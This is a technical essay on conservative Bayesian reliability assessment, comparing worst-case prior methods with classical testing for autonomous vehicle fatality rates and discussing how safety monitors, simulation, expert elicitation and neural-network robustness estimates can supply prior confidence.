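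A possibly perfect safety monitor fits this pattern well. A whole vehicle does not, because its floor is above zero.

### Each question has its own worst case

Bishop and colleagues warned against finding one worst-case prior and using it for every purpose, and Zhao and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. The protection system provides a small example. An expert is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, and the system has handled 50 demands without a failure. Each worst-case prior below puts 90% of the probability at 0.0005, but the location of the other 10% varies. The last column gives the result of reusing the prior from the first row.

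| Question | Worst position for the other 10% | Correct worst-case answer | Answer with the first row's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the next demand to fail? | 0.021 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| How confident can the expert be that the pfd is at most 0.001? | just above 0.001 | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| How likely are the next 500 demands all to succeed? | 0.0054 | 72.2% | 74.9% |

Whether a claimed bound holds depends only on which side of it the system's pfd lies. The worst case therefore places the doubt just beyond the bound, where a bad system is least likely to have failed during the test. The chance of failure on the next demand, which equals the expected pfd, also depends on how bad the bad system is. For this measure, the worst case places the doubt further out, at about one failure in 50 demands, although a system that bad would often have failed during the test.

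The correct worst case is the lowest answer that any admissible prior gives, so any error from reusing a prior makes the answer too optimistic, which is dangerous when judging safety.

They can also be much bigger than in the table. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a vehicle with weak prior confidence, θ = 0.1, has driven 200 million miles without a death. The worst prior for the expected pfm puts the remaining 90% of its probability at 1.06 × 10⁻⁸, slightly below the human rate. An assessor who reused this prior to judge whether the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers would report 100% confidence, because every pfm the prior allows satisfies that claim. The correct worst-case confidence is 49%.

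The opposite mistake, using the worst prior for the bound to find the worst-case expected pfm, is just as easy to make. With θ = 0.9 and one million miles without a death, that prior gives an expected pfm of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, about a ninth of the human rate. The correct worst case is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, more than three times the human rate.

If the expert carries over the 0.13% chance of failure from the first row instead of the prior, the chance of 500 successes in a row comes out as 0.9987⁵⁰⁰, or about 53%. This is safe, but well below the 72% that the evidence supports.

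### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians used sets of priors well before anyone applied them to reactor software. In robust Bayesian analysis, they repeat an inference over a set of plausible priors, and sometimes over several likelihoods, to see how much the result changes. The choice of prior hardly matters if the highest and lowest results are close together, but a wide gap means the data are not enough to settle the question.

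In the vehicle example, after 69 million miles without a death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal gets a posterior confidence between 95% and 100%, depending on the rest of the prior. With 10% prior confidence, the range is 19% to 100%. A robust analyst would say the second result depends almost completely on the prior. A CBI assessor looks only at the lower end of the range, and would reject the second claim because 19% is too low, regardless of how wide the range is.

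Researchers in imprecise probability go further and treat the set of priors as the proper description of what a person believes. On that view, the answer in the second case is "between 19% and 100%", and demanding a single number would be wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, place CBI among these approaches as a form of Γ-maximin decision-making, where Γ is the set of priors. The assessor finds the worst case for accepting the system and for rejecting it, then picks the option whose worst case is better.

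The worst-case prior describes a vehicle that is either a hundred times safer than a human driver or very slightly worse than one, with nothing in between. Salako and Muhammad answer the objection that nobody believes this by saying that the prior is not meant to represent anyone's beliefs. The assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and the two-point prior is a possibility that those constraints do not rule out. This seems right. An assessor who finds the prior incredible must have some further reason, and can state it as another constraint if the evidence supports it.

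The worst-case prior in CBI depends on the test results. This doesn't break the rule against choosing a personal prior after seeing the data, because the assessor fixes the set of priors beforehand, updates every prior in it and then takes the lowest result.

The method is conservative only about the prior. Every calculation so far assumes that trials are independent. If failures come in clusters, the worst case over all priors may still be too optimistic.

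### A general method of solution

For years, researchers solved each CBI problem with a proof of its own, and changing the question or adding a belief meant starting again. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper replaces many of these proofs with one procedure. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and states a probability wᵢ for each. Let A(x) be the chance of the desired outcome for a system whose failure probability is x. For surviving the next m demands, A(x) is (1 − x)ᵐ. The task is to choose one point xᵢ in each interval so as to make

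Σ wᵢL(xᵢ)A(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢL(xᵢ)

as small as possible. One point per interval is enough for the same reason as in the vehicle proof, where three points could replace any prior. This turns a search over all possible distributions into a search over a handful of numbers.

Salako and Muhammad also work out where the points go for the chance of surviving m more demands. If the record contains no failures, one value acts as an attractor. The interval that contains the attractor has all its probability at that value, and every other interval has all its probability at the endpoint nearest the attractor. In the table above, the attractor for 500 future demands was 0.0054, so the expert's 90% sat at 0.0005, the upper end of its interval.

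If there have been failures, a second value, below the observed failure rate, acts as a repeller. Each interval to its left has its probability at the lower end, as far from the repeller as possible, so the lowest interval has all of its probability at zero. The failures then rule out that interval, because a system with zero probability of failure cannot have failed. If the assessor has stated beliefs about only two intervals, the remaining one extends up to certain failure, and the worst-case chance of future success is zero. The assessor therefore needs at least three intervals to get a useful answer after a failure.

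To find the worst case, the assessor can use a method for minimising fractions that Dinkelbach published in 1967. The assessor starts with any guess φ, picks the point in each interval where L(x)(A(x) − φ) is smallest, calculates the fraction with these points, and uses the result as the next guess. If these points make the sum of wᵢL(xᵢ)(A(xᵢ) − φ) negative, they give a fraction below φ, so the guess was too high. When the sum is zero, φ is the worst case.

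For the 500 demands, a first guess of 100% places the doubtful 10% at 0.0048 and gives 72.22%. The next round moves it to 0.0054 and gives 72.18%, and further rounds change nothing at that precision. Salako and Muhammad report that the iteration converged quickly in every case they checked. They expect the same for a much wider class of CBI problems but have not proved it.

Salako and Muhammad also use the procedure to measure how much the shape of a prior can affect the number of demands needed. Littlewood and Wright had earlier used a uniform prior, with every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts about the prior: the probabilities it gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with those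 facts, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 in the worst case.

An assessor with good reasons for the even prior could state the probabilities it assigns to more and narrower intervals. The worst case would then approach the ordinary Bayesian answer, which requires fewer failure-free demands. Without such reasons, an assessor who used the even prior would require only about a tenth of the failure-free demands needed in the worst case.

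## When does the conservative Bayesian method ask for more evidence than the classical one?

To be 95% confident that a vehicle's fatality rate is no worse than the human one, an assessor using CBI needs 69 million miles without a death if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. The classical test takes 275 million whatever anybody believed beforehand, so the two methods must agree at some θ in between. For failure probabilities this small, the two failure-free formulas simplify to

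CBI: n = ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Classical: n = ln[1 / (1 − c)] / p

and they are equal when

c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c)) = [1 / (1 − c)]^(1 − ε/p)

With c = 0.95 and a goal one hundredth of the bound, the left side is 19(1 − θ)/θ and the right side is 20^0.99, or 19.4, so θ = 19/(19 + 19.4), just under 0.495. CBI therefore needs fewer miles than the classical test only if the assessor starts out believing there is at least about a 50% chance that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Driving 275 million miles without a death multiplies the odds that the vehicle meets the goal by 19.4, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the assessor has to start with roughly even odds.

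| Method | Miles without a death | Chance that a vehicle exactly at the human rate gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 5% |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 0.6% |
| CBI, θ = 0.3 | 351 million | 2% |
| CBI, θ = 0.5 | 273 million | 5% |
| CBI, θ = 0.7 | 194 million | 12% |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 47% |

At θ = 0.95 the required distance is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide.

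The prior confidence θ at which both methods require the same number of miles depends on how far the bound is from the goal. CBI requires fewer miles than the classical test only if θ exceeds 0.56 when the goal is one tenth of the bound, or 0.81 when it is half the bound. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs fewer miles under CBI for any bound more than a third above the goal, but more for a tighter bound, because no test can easily separate a vehicle at the goal from one slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that CBI always requires more driving when the bound is close enough to the goal.

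The less demanding example, for vehicles on farms or industrial sites, follows the same pattern at distances short enough for a developer to drive. The goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, again with 95% confidence.

| Claimed bound | Classical | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 miles | 300 | 75 | 520 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 830 | 5,700 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 51,000 |
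| 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 210,000 |

A machine that covers 20 miles a day would finish the 830 miles in six weeks and the 5,700 miles in a little over nine months, so even a sceptical assessor can get an answer within a year.

### Why "neutral" priors land near the classical answer

Many Bayesian analysts avoid the argument about θ by choosing a standard prior that is supposed to express ignorance. One such prior is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, it gives a posterior confidence of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. The classical confidence is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the uniform prior needs one mile fewer to reach the same confidence. Likewise, with k failures in n miles, the uniform prior gives the confidence that the classical method would give for k failures in n + 1 miles.

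Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace the test distance in ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, to a Bayesian derivation with a flat prior. An engineer who follows the standard's example can read the result as classical or Bayesian.

The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which rises steeply as x approaches zero. Statisticians like it because, unlike a uniform prior, it gives the same answer whether they write the unknown as a failure rate or as, say, the average distance between failures. The extra weight near zero favours the safety claim, so the distance required for a failure-free test falls from 3.0/p to 1.9/p. For the human fatality rate, that is 176 million miles, and a vehicle with exactly that rate has a 15% chance of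 driving that far without a death. Betschinske and colleagues object that this weighting contradicts the principle of indifference, under which somebody who knows nothing should treat all values alike. In their view, choosing a Bayesian method does not in itself justify less test driving.

Both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior treat the vehicle as almost certainly less safe than a human driver. The uniform prior puts the chance that it is as safe at 1 in 92 million, and the Jeffreys prior at about 1 in 15,000. An assessor who believed either figure would never allow the vehicle on the road. The results look reasonable only because a short drive removes nearly all of the doubt, which does not happen under CBI. If an assessor kept only the uniform prior's probability of meeting the engineering goal, about 1 in 9 billion, and assumed the worst case for the rest of the prior, the required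 distance would be 2.4 billion miles instead of 275 million.

### What one death costs

When somebody dies, the comparison changes completely. The worst case then has the good vehicle at the floor, p_l, and the bad one just above the bound, so after k deaths in n miles the odds on the good vehicle are

θ p_lᵏ(1 − p_l)ⁿ⁻ᵏ to (1 − θ) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Setting these odds equal to c to 1 − c, taking logarithms and dropping the terms that are negligible at this scale gives

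n ≈ {ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] + k ln(p/p_l)} / p

The first term is the earlier failure-free requirement, and each death adds ln(p/p_l)/p miles. The formula applies when θ is no higher than c and the floor is far below the bound. The distance must also be less than k ln(ε/p_l)/(ε − p_l), so that the worst case puts the good vehicle at the floor. In Zhao and colleagues' example, that limit is 106 billion miles per death. Beyond it, the worst case puts the good vehicle at the goal, so ε replaces p_l in the formula and the divisor becomes p − ε.

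For the human fatality rate, with 90% prior confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one death raises the conservative Bayesian requirement from 69 million to 1.56 billion miles, while the exact classical requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. In the worst case, a death is about 11 million times more likely for the bad vehicle than for the good one, so one death divides the odds that the vehicle is good by about 11 million. Each 64 million miles without a death doubles those odds, and it takes more than 23 doublings to return them to their earlier value.

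After one death, strong prior confidence does little to reduce the driving required. An assessor who was initially 10% confident that the vehicle met its goal needs 1.96 billion miles, only a quarter more than one who was 90% confident. An assessor would need less driving than the classical test requires only if they had initially put the chance that the vehicle missed its goal below 1 in 1.8 million.

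The floor matters more than θ, although it looks like a technicality.

| Floor, per mile | Miles after one death, θ = 0.9 | Miles after one death, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.98 billion | 2.38 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.56 billion | 1.96 billion |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1.13 billion | 1.54 billion |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.71 billion | 1.11 billion |
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the goal itself) | 0.50 billion | 0.90 billion |

Lowering the floor by a factor of ten adds 211 million miles to the requirement for each death. Even if the floor is raised to the goal, its highest possible value, the requirement is still above the classical 435 million miles.

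A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ is extremely low. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and a vehicle at that floor would cause one death in roughly 330 years if it did all of that driving. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the floor from accident statistics for causes such as tyre and engine failure. Such statistics might well support a floor nearer 10⁻¹¹, or about 30 deaths a year over the same mileage, which would cut the required test driving by more than half. But the assessor states the floor as a certainty, and setting it too high makes the result too optimistic. An assessor who is unsure therefore has to choose the lower floor and accept more test driving.

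### The published comparison

Zhao and colleagues compare the methods on two records with deaths, for a target of 95% confidence and θ = 0.9. The formula reproduces both of their CBI figures. For a claimed bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ and one death, it gives (0.75 + 15.23)/(4.12 × 10⁻⁹), or 3.88 billion miles, and for 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ and 43 deaths, it gives 78.9 billion miles.

| Claim and record | Their "Classical" figure | Exact classical bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | CBI |
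|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, one death | 0.243 billion | 1.15 billion | 1.15 billion | 0.95 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, 43 deaths | 4.97 billion | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion | 6.3 billion | 78.9 billion |

The "Classical" figures come from the RAND formula, which solves the different and easier problem of when a fleet with the stated rate could show that it is safer than human drivers. The rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ is the human rate divided by 2.645, exactly the rate at which that formula predicts one death. Kalra and Paddock restrict the approximation behind their formula to cases with more than 30 expected failures, so it should not be used for one. With one death in 243 million miles, the exact method gives 74% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, and only 26% confidence in the bound that Zhao and colleagues list beside that mileage.

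The exact classical bound matches the uniform-prior column, as the algebra requires. Zhao and colleagues report that with 43 deaths, CBI requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. Compared with the exact bound, it requires about 12 times as many. With one death, it requires 3.4 times as many miles as the exact bound, whereas their "Classical" figure implies a factor of 16.

They defend the gap as serving public safety, because CBI avoids hidden optimism in the prior. That defence is fair for a single death but weak for a long record. Each death adds about 1.49 billion miles to the distance needed to support a claim that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet therefore makes progress only if it averages more than 1.49 billion miles per death, which is 16 times the human average. A fleet that is truly twice as safe as human drivers averages one death every 183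 million miles. Under CBI with these two beliefs, worst-case confidence in the claim falls towards zero as that fleet accumulates miles, even though the claim is true. The same fleet would have more than a 90% chance of passing a classical test of three billion miles.

This happens because the worst-case prior contains no vehicle that misses the goal but still satisfies the claim. After many deaths the fleet clearly isn't near-perfect, and the only alternative in the prior is a vehicle worse than a human driver. Few assessors would accept that reasoning, and they can block it by stating one more belief. If the assessor splits the 10% doubt equally between vehicles that miss the goal but are at least twice as safe as human drivers and vehicles worse than that, the requirement after one death falls from 1.56 billion miles to 700 million. For the fleet that is twice as safe, assigning any fixed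 probability, however small, to a rate between a quarter and three-quarters of the human one makes confidence rise towards 100% in the long run. The assessor should state the extra belief before any deaths occur, because one added afterwards to rescue the claim would deserve little trust.

### Recovering from a fatality

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose fleet has driven n₁ miles without a death. The company makes the strongest claim this record supports, and then a death occurs. Because there is no sign of a design fault, the company attributes the death to bad luck, keeps its prior confidence and asks for permission to continue testing. Zhao and colleagues plot how many further miles without a death, n₂, the company needs before it can make the same claim again. With θ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, their formulas give the following distances.

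| Miles before the death | Bound that those miles supported | Further miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 69 times the human rate | 27 million |
| 69 million | the human rate | 1.49 billion |
| 1 billion | 1/13 of the human rate | 16 billion |
| 20 billion | 1/74 | 66 billion |
| 100 billion | 1/94 | 8.9 billion |
| No limit | approaches 1/100, the goal | approaches 9.2 billion |

The curve rises at first because a longer clean record supports a stricter claim, which takes more miles to restore after a death. It falls after about 20 billion miles because the bound is by then close to the goal, and further clean driving hardly tightens it. The total distance needed with one death on the record therefore grows slowly, from 86 billion miles after 20 billion clean miles to 106 billion after 97 billion. The clean miles count towards that total, so the distance left to drive falls from 66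 billion miles to 9 billion.

The further distance stops falling when the total reaches 106 billion miles, where the worst-case assumption about a good vehicle moves from the floor to the goal. A vehicle at the goal would average 11.6 deaths over that total, so a record of only one death is as improbable for it as for a vehicle at the floor. Beyond that total, the further distance rises slightly.

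As the clean record grows without limit, the further distance approaches 1/ε, the distance over which a vehicle exactly at the goal averages one death. This limit does not depend on θ or c. No fleet will drive 20 billion miles before its first fatality, so in practice only the rising part of the curve matters. On that part, a company that has just shown parity with human drivers must drive more than 20 times as far again.

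A classical tester who had planned from the start to allow one death would need 58% more driving than for a failure-free test, whatever the bound. A tester who had planned for no deaths fails the test if one occurs, and Betschinske and colleagues explain that this tester may not extend the test, because that would break the guaranteed error rate. Depending on how severe the failure was, they say, the developer must modify the system and start a new test.

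Bayesian updating has no such rule, and a posterior probability means the same thing whenever the company looks at it. Betschinske and colleagues note that statisticians still disagree about how far this settles the matter. They add that anyone who wants a guaranteed limit on how often bad systems pass, whether Bayesian or classical, must account for the stopping rule.

### Guaranteed error rates or a direct probability

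The classical method has the advantage of limiting the chance of passing a bad vehicle to 5% without a prior. CBI does not guarantee that limit if the regulator picks the wrong θ. With 90% prior confidence, the test is only 69 million miles long, and a vehicle exactly at the human rate has a 47% chance of passing it.

Suppose a regulator relies on that 90% and receives 100 vehicle designs. If 90 of them meet the goal and the other 10 are slightly worse than human drivers, about 89 good designs and 5 bad ones pass. About 5% of the approved designs are then bad, which is consistent with 95% posterior confidence. But if only 50 of the designs meet the goal, about 23 bad ones pass and make up 32% of the approvals, compared with 5% under the classical test.

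If only 10 of the 100 designs meet the goal, the classical test passes nearly all 10 and four or five of the 90 bad ones, so again 32% of the approved designs are bad. A CBI assessor who correctly set θ at 0.1 would have required 476 million miles and kept the bad share at 5%. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge the underlying limitation in a footnote to their RAND report, where they distinguish a confidence level from a probability.

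The strongest argument for CBI is that it can use evidence the classical formula leaves out. The classical test requires the same 275 million miles from a developer who has thoroughly verified a simple safety monitor as from one who has verified nothing. Betschinske and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods can in principle use such knowledge, but point out that there is no standard procedure for turning it into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend the flat prior. They also warn that small software changes can make experience with an earlier system unrepresentative of the current one.

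CBI answers only part of this objection. It removes the arbitrary shape of the prior, and the flat prior that Betschinske and colleagues prefer is also a very strange opinion to hold about a vehicle proposed for road use. But the objection still applies fully to θ. For a failure-free record, the required distance can be 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on θ. For a record with deaths, the floor needs the same scrutiny.

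An assessor who cannot settle on a value can run the calculation backwards and ask what prior confidence the claim would need. For a failure-free record the answer is

θ = c / [c + (1 − c)e^(n(p − ε))]

After 200 million miles without a death, 95% confidence in at least human-level safety requires θ of at least 0.69, and the regulator can ask the developer to justify that value. If there had been one death in those miles, the developer would have to justify a prior doubt of less than 1 in 23 million, which no plausible evidence about a vehicle's design could support.

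## Where can prior confidence in a learned component come from?

To give 95% confidence that the vehicle meets its goal, a failure-free road test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1 if the prior confidence θ is 0.9, but by 171 if θ is 0.1. Raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81, and the evidence for that has to be gathered before the road test.

The odds can also be used to express a change in confidence as miles of driving. In the example of human-level safety with a goal a hundred times stricter, driving 204 million miles without a death multiplies the odds by 9. An assessor whose confidence rises from 50% to 90% after reading a verification report therefore treats the report as equivalent to 204 million miles of driving without a death. Even a rise from 80% to 90% is equivalent to 75 million miles, more than the 69 million of the road test that follows.

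Bayes' rule shows how well such a report must distinguish designs that meet the goal from those that miss it. Evidence multiplies the odds that a design meets the goal by the chance of seeing that evidence if it does, divided by the chance if it does not. If every design that meets the goal passes a review, and a third of those that miss it also pass, then passing multiplies the odds by 3. Raising an assessor's confidence from 10% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81, so the review could pass at most 1 in 81 of the designs that miss the goal. Some designs that miss the goal may be only slightly worse than a human driver, and few reviews could tell them from much safer ones.

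### Earlier systems and simple monitors

In their vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the record of similar systems. The assessor takes the fraction of earlier systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no safety faults, and lowers it somewhat because the data may be unreliable. If just 29 similar systems were all free of safety faults, the assessor has 95% classical confidence that at least 90% of such systems are.

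Finding out whether each earlier vehicle met the goal is much harder. Each one would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, so checking 29 of them would take about 800 billion miles. For an industrial robot with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, each earlier model needs only 30,000 failure-free miles, which a manufacturer could plausibly collect.

For road vehicles, Zhao and colleagues hope to get most of the prior confidence from a safety monitor that uses no machine learning. Its task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, may be simple enough for engineers to specify completely and verify by conventional methods. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a related design, the simplex architecture, in which a simpler, formally verified classifier takes over whenever the main classifier's confidence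 is low. This helps only if the main classifier's confidence is usually low when it is wrong, since errors made with high confidence don't trigger the switch.

A fault-free monitor does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The monitor in Salako and Muhammad's example works from tracked objects and the proposed path. If a learned detector supplies those tracks and misses a pedestrian, the monitor may correctly follow its specification and still approve a path through that person. A monitor also cannot prevent crashes that the car has no way to avoid. If those crashes alone would cause deaths at more than 1% of the rate for human drivers, no software can make the car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and θ should be zero whatever the engineers have proved.

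If the monitor is imperfect, its success also depends on which errors the learned channel makes. Suppose it catches 99.9% of proposals to swerve or brake too hard, but only 90% of paths that cross a partly hidden pedestrian. Suppose an update then makes the planner much better overall.

| Per million miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous swerving or braking proposed | 990 | 100 |
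| Paths across a partly hidden pedestrian proposed | 10 | 100 |
| All unsafe proposals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unsafe proposals that the monitor misses | 2 | 10 |

The planner makes 80% fewer errors, yet five times as many get past the monitor. The monitor's success rate has fallen from 99.8% to 95%, although the monitor itself has not changed. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a monitor's success rate measured with one planner will hold for another. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe the general problem of dividing a reliability target between two channels as unsolved, because a difficult input is likely to cause both to fail.

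A fault-free monitor would avoid this problem because it would catch every error it is specified to catch, whatever mix of errors occurs. Fault-freeness is therefore a better basis for θ than a measured success rate, provided that the specification covers the errors that matter.

### Simulation and the records of test drivers

By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles counted as real ones, 476 million of them without a death would be enough even for an assessor with θ = 0.1. The value of simulation therefore depends almost entirely on whether the simulator reproduces the situations that lead to deaths.

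Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the simulator leaves those situations out, so that any vehicle would finish without a death. A vehicle slightly worse than a human driver then has at least a 20% chance of a clean record, however long the simulation runs, so the record cannot multiply the odds by more than 5. A billion simulated miles without a death would raise a prior confidence of 10% to only 34%. The record could supply the full factor of 81 only if the assessor put the chance of such an omission below 1 in 81.

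In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) accept simulation provided its makers can justify its fidelity, it covers enough scenarios and some real-world testing supports it. Real tests can reduce doubt about a simulator, but they rarely include the fatal situations that matter most.

Test cars with a human driver on board also produce records of disengagements, in which the driver takes over or the car hands back control. Disengagements happen far more often than crashes. Zhao and colleagues (2019) fitted software reliability growth models, which extrapolate a changing failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the forecasts useful for planning tests.

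However, they warn against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and a dangerous moment that nobody notices goes unlogged. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and intervene too late. Even if the trend is accurate, the latest update may not have followed it.

In the longer vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues still consider such a forecast a legitimate source for the prior if someone first cleans the logs and shows that the model's predictions made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked these models at such high confidence levels.

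### What tests of a neural network can establish

Formal verification can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given image. Zhao, Banks and colleagues accept that this local result cannot by itself justify a claim about the whole system. They look for a prior in how the network was developed, and divide the network's error probability into three parts. The *Bayes error* remains even for the best possible classifier, for example because two people would label the same image differently. The *approximation error* arises because the chosen type of network cannot match that classifier. The *estimation error* arises because training did not find the best network of that type.

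Good design and training reduce the approximation and estimation errors, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest that an assessor could have some confidence that both are zero. They compare this with confidence that a conventional program is fault-free. The comparison seems weak, because engineers can sometimes prove that a short program meets its specification but have no comparable way to show that both errors are zero in a trained network.

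A more concrete proposal combines many local tests into one error rate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, present it as a source of the prior knowledge that the vehicle study needed. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The Opᵢ describe the operational profile, which the method estimates by smoothing a sample of operational data.

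The assessor makes the cells smaller than the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, so that each cell should contain only one correct answer. The assessor then estimates λᵢ by testing random inputs from the cell. If errors are very rare, multilevel splitting saves computation by breaking, for example, a one-in-a-million chance into about six successive one-in-ten steps.

The correct label matters because robustness alone proves little. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust and useless.

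The 2021 paper tests the method on three sets of points in a square and on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average error over cells, unweighted | Estimated λ, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
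| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The estimate is worse than the ordinary test error on both image collections, because small changes to an image often make the networks misclassify it. For MNIST, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use lowers the figure from 10.66% to 3.65%, which indicates that the network is most fragile on inputs that rarely occur.

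For the points, the estimate is lower than the test error, which should worry an assessor. The method assumes that the data represent actual use. If the test set also represents actual use, its error rate directly estimates λ, and for the sparse data that rate is almost ten times higher than the method's figure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to robust classifiers. A more likely explanation is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the classifier's majority answer in such a cell as the truth, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. The gap is smallest for the dense data, as we would expect if empty cells were the cause. Zhao, Huang and colleagues recognise that their labelling rule fails where a classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

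The published confidence bounds also need checking. For the main example, the paper reports a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, but its formula gives a bound of 0.88% for that variance. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Images pose a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Splitting each of MNIST's 784 pixels into just two brightness levels would give about 10²³⁶ cells. The 2021 paper therefore compresses the images to 8 or 16 features and tests only the most heavily used cells. It gives no confidence bound for either collection.

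Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of regions, which lets them calculate a bound. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. This lowered the estimated error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images from a simulated underwater robot. But on a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it cut the detector's precision score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the classifier less reliable overall.

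An error bound with a stated confidence is the kind of belief CBI needs. In the main example, ε would be 0.49% (or 0.88%) and θ would be 0.975, reduced for any doubts the assessor has about the method's assumptions. This could support a modest claim about a component. But a classifier with an error rate of 0.49%, giving ten answers a second at 30 miles per hour, would be wrong about six times a mile. Such an estimate provides almost no evidence about whether a vehicle kills someone less than once in nine billion miles.

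Later work has extended the method's treatment of robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to measuring how often small disturbances cause errors, and *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for this. The 2021 model assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, whereas *Non-parametric probabilistic robustness*, a 2026 conference paper cited in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution of disturbances is unknown. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies imprecise probabilities to language models.

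### Asking experts

None of this evidence gives a value of θ by itself, so somebody has to judge how much confidence it justifies. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal expert elicitation, in which experts study the evidence, consider possible successes and failures, and say how much each would surprise them. For the vehicle, an interviewer might ask how surprised they would be by a death within the first billion miles. A vehicle exactly at the engineering goal has a 10% chance of one, while a vehicle at the human rate is almost certain to have one. Experts may find this easier to judge than a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. CBI can also use a belief about the chance of passing a given number of tests.

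The American nuclear risk assessments known as NUREG-1150 used formal expert elicitation to obtain probability distributions for quantities on which experiments and analysis gave too little information. Salako and Muhammad say that elicitation aims for a transparent and reproducible judgement with less bias, and that there is no objectively correct prior for the experts to discover.

An expert is well calibrated if the statements they make with 90% confidence turn out true 90% of the time. Hardly anyone can check calibration for judgments about very small failure probabilities, so experts get almost no feedback on these judgments, and there is little direct evidence of how well calibrated they are.

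The Space Shuttle is one of the few cases where such estimates can be checked against what happened. In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. A single case is weak evidence about experts in general, but these estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 within one organisation, and the engineers' were much closer to the actual loss rate. A regulator should therefore be wary of taking θ from a developer's management.

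An overconfident prior makes the final confidence too high. If an assessor is 90% confident that each vehicle meets the goal, but only 70% of such vehicles do, 69 million miles without a death justify a worst-case confidence of 83%, not 95%.

### Justifying the floor

For a whole vehicle, the floor can come from statistics on hardware failures such as burst tyres. For a classifier, Salako and Muhammad cite perception benchmarks: a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors, and a benchmark covering 27 cities, on which strong detectors still missed pedestrians. An estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the same data, can also help.

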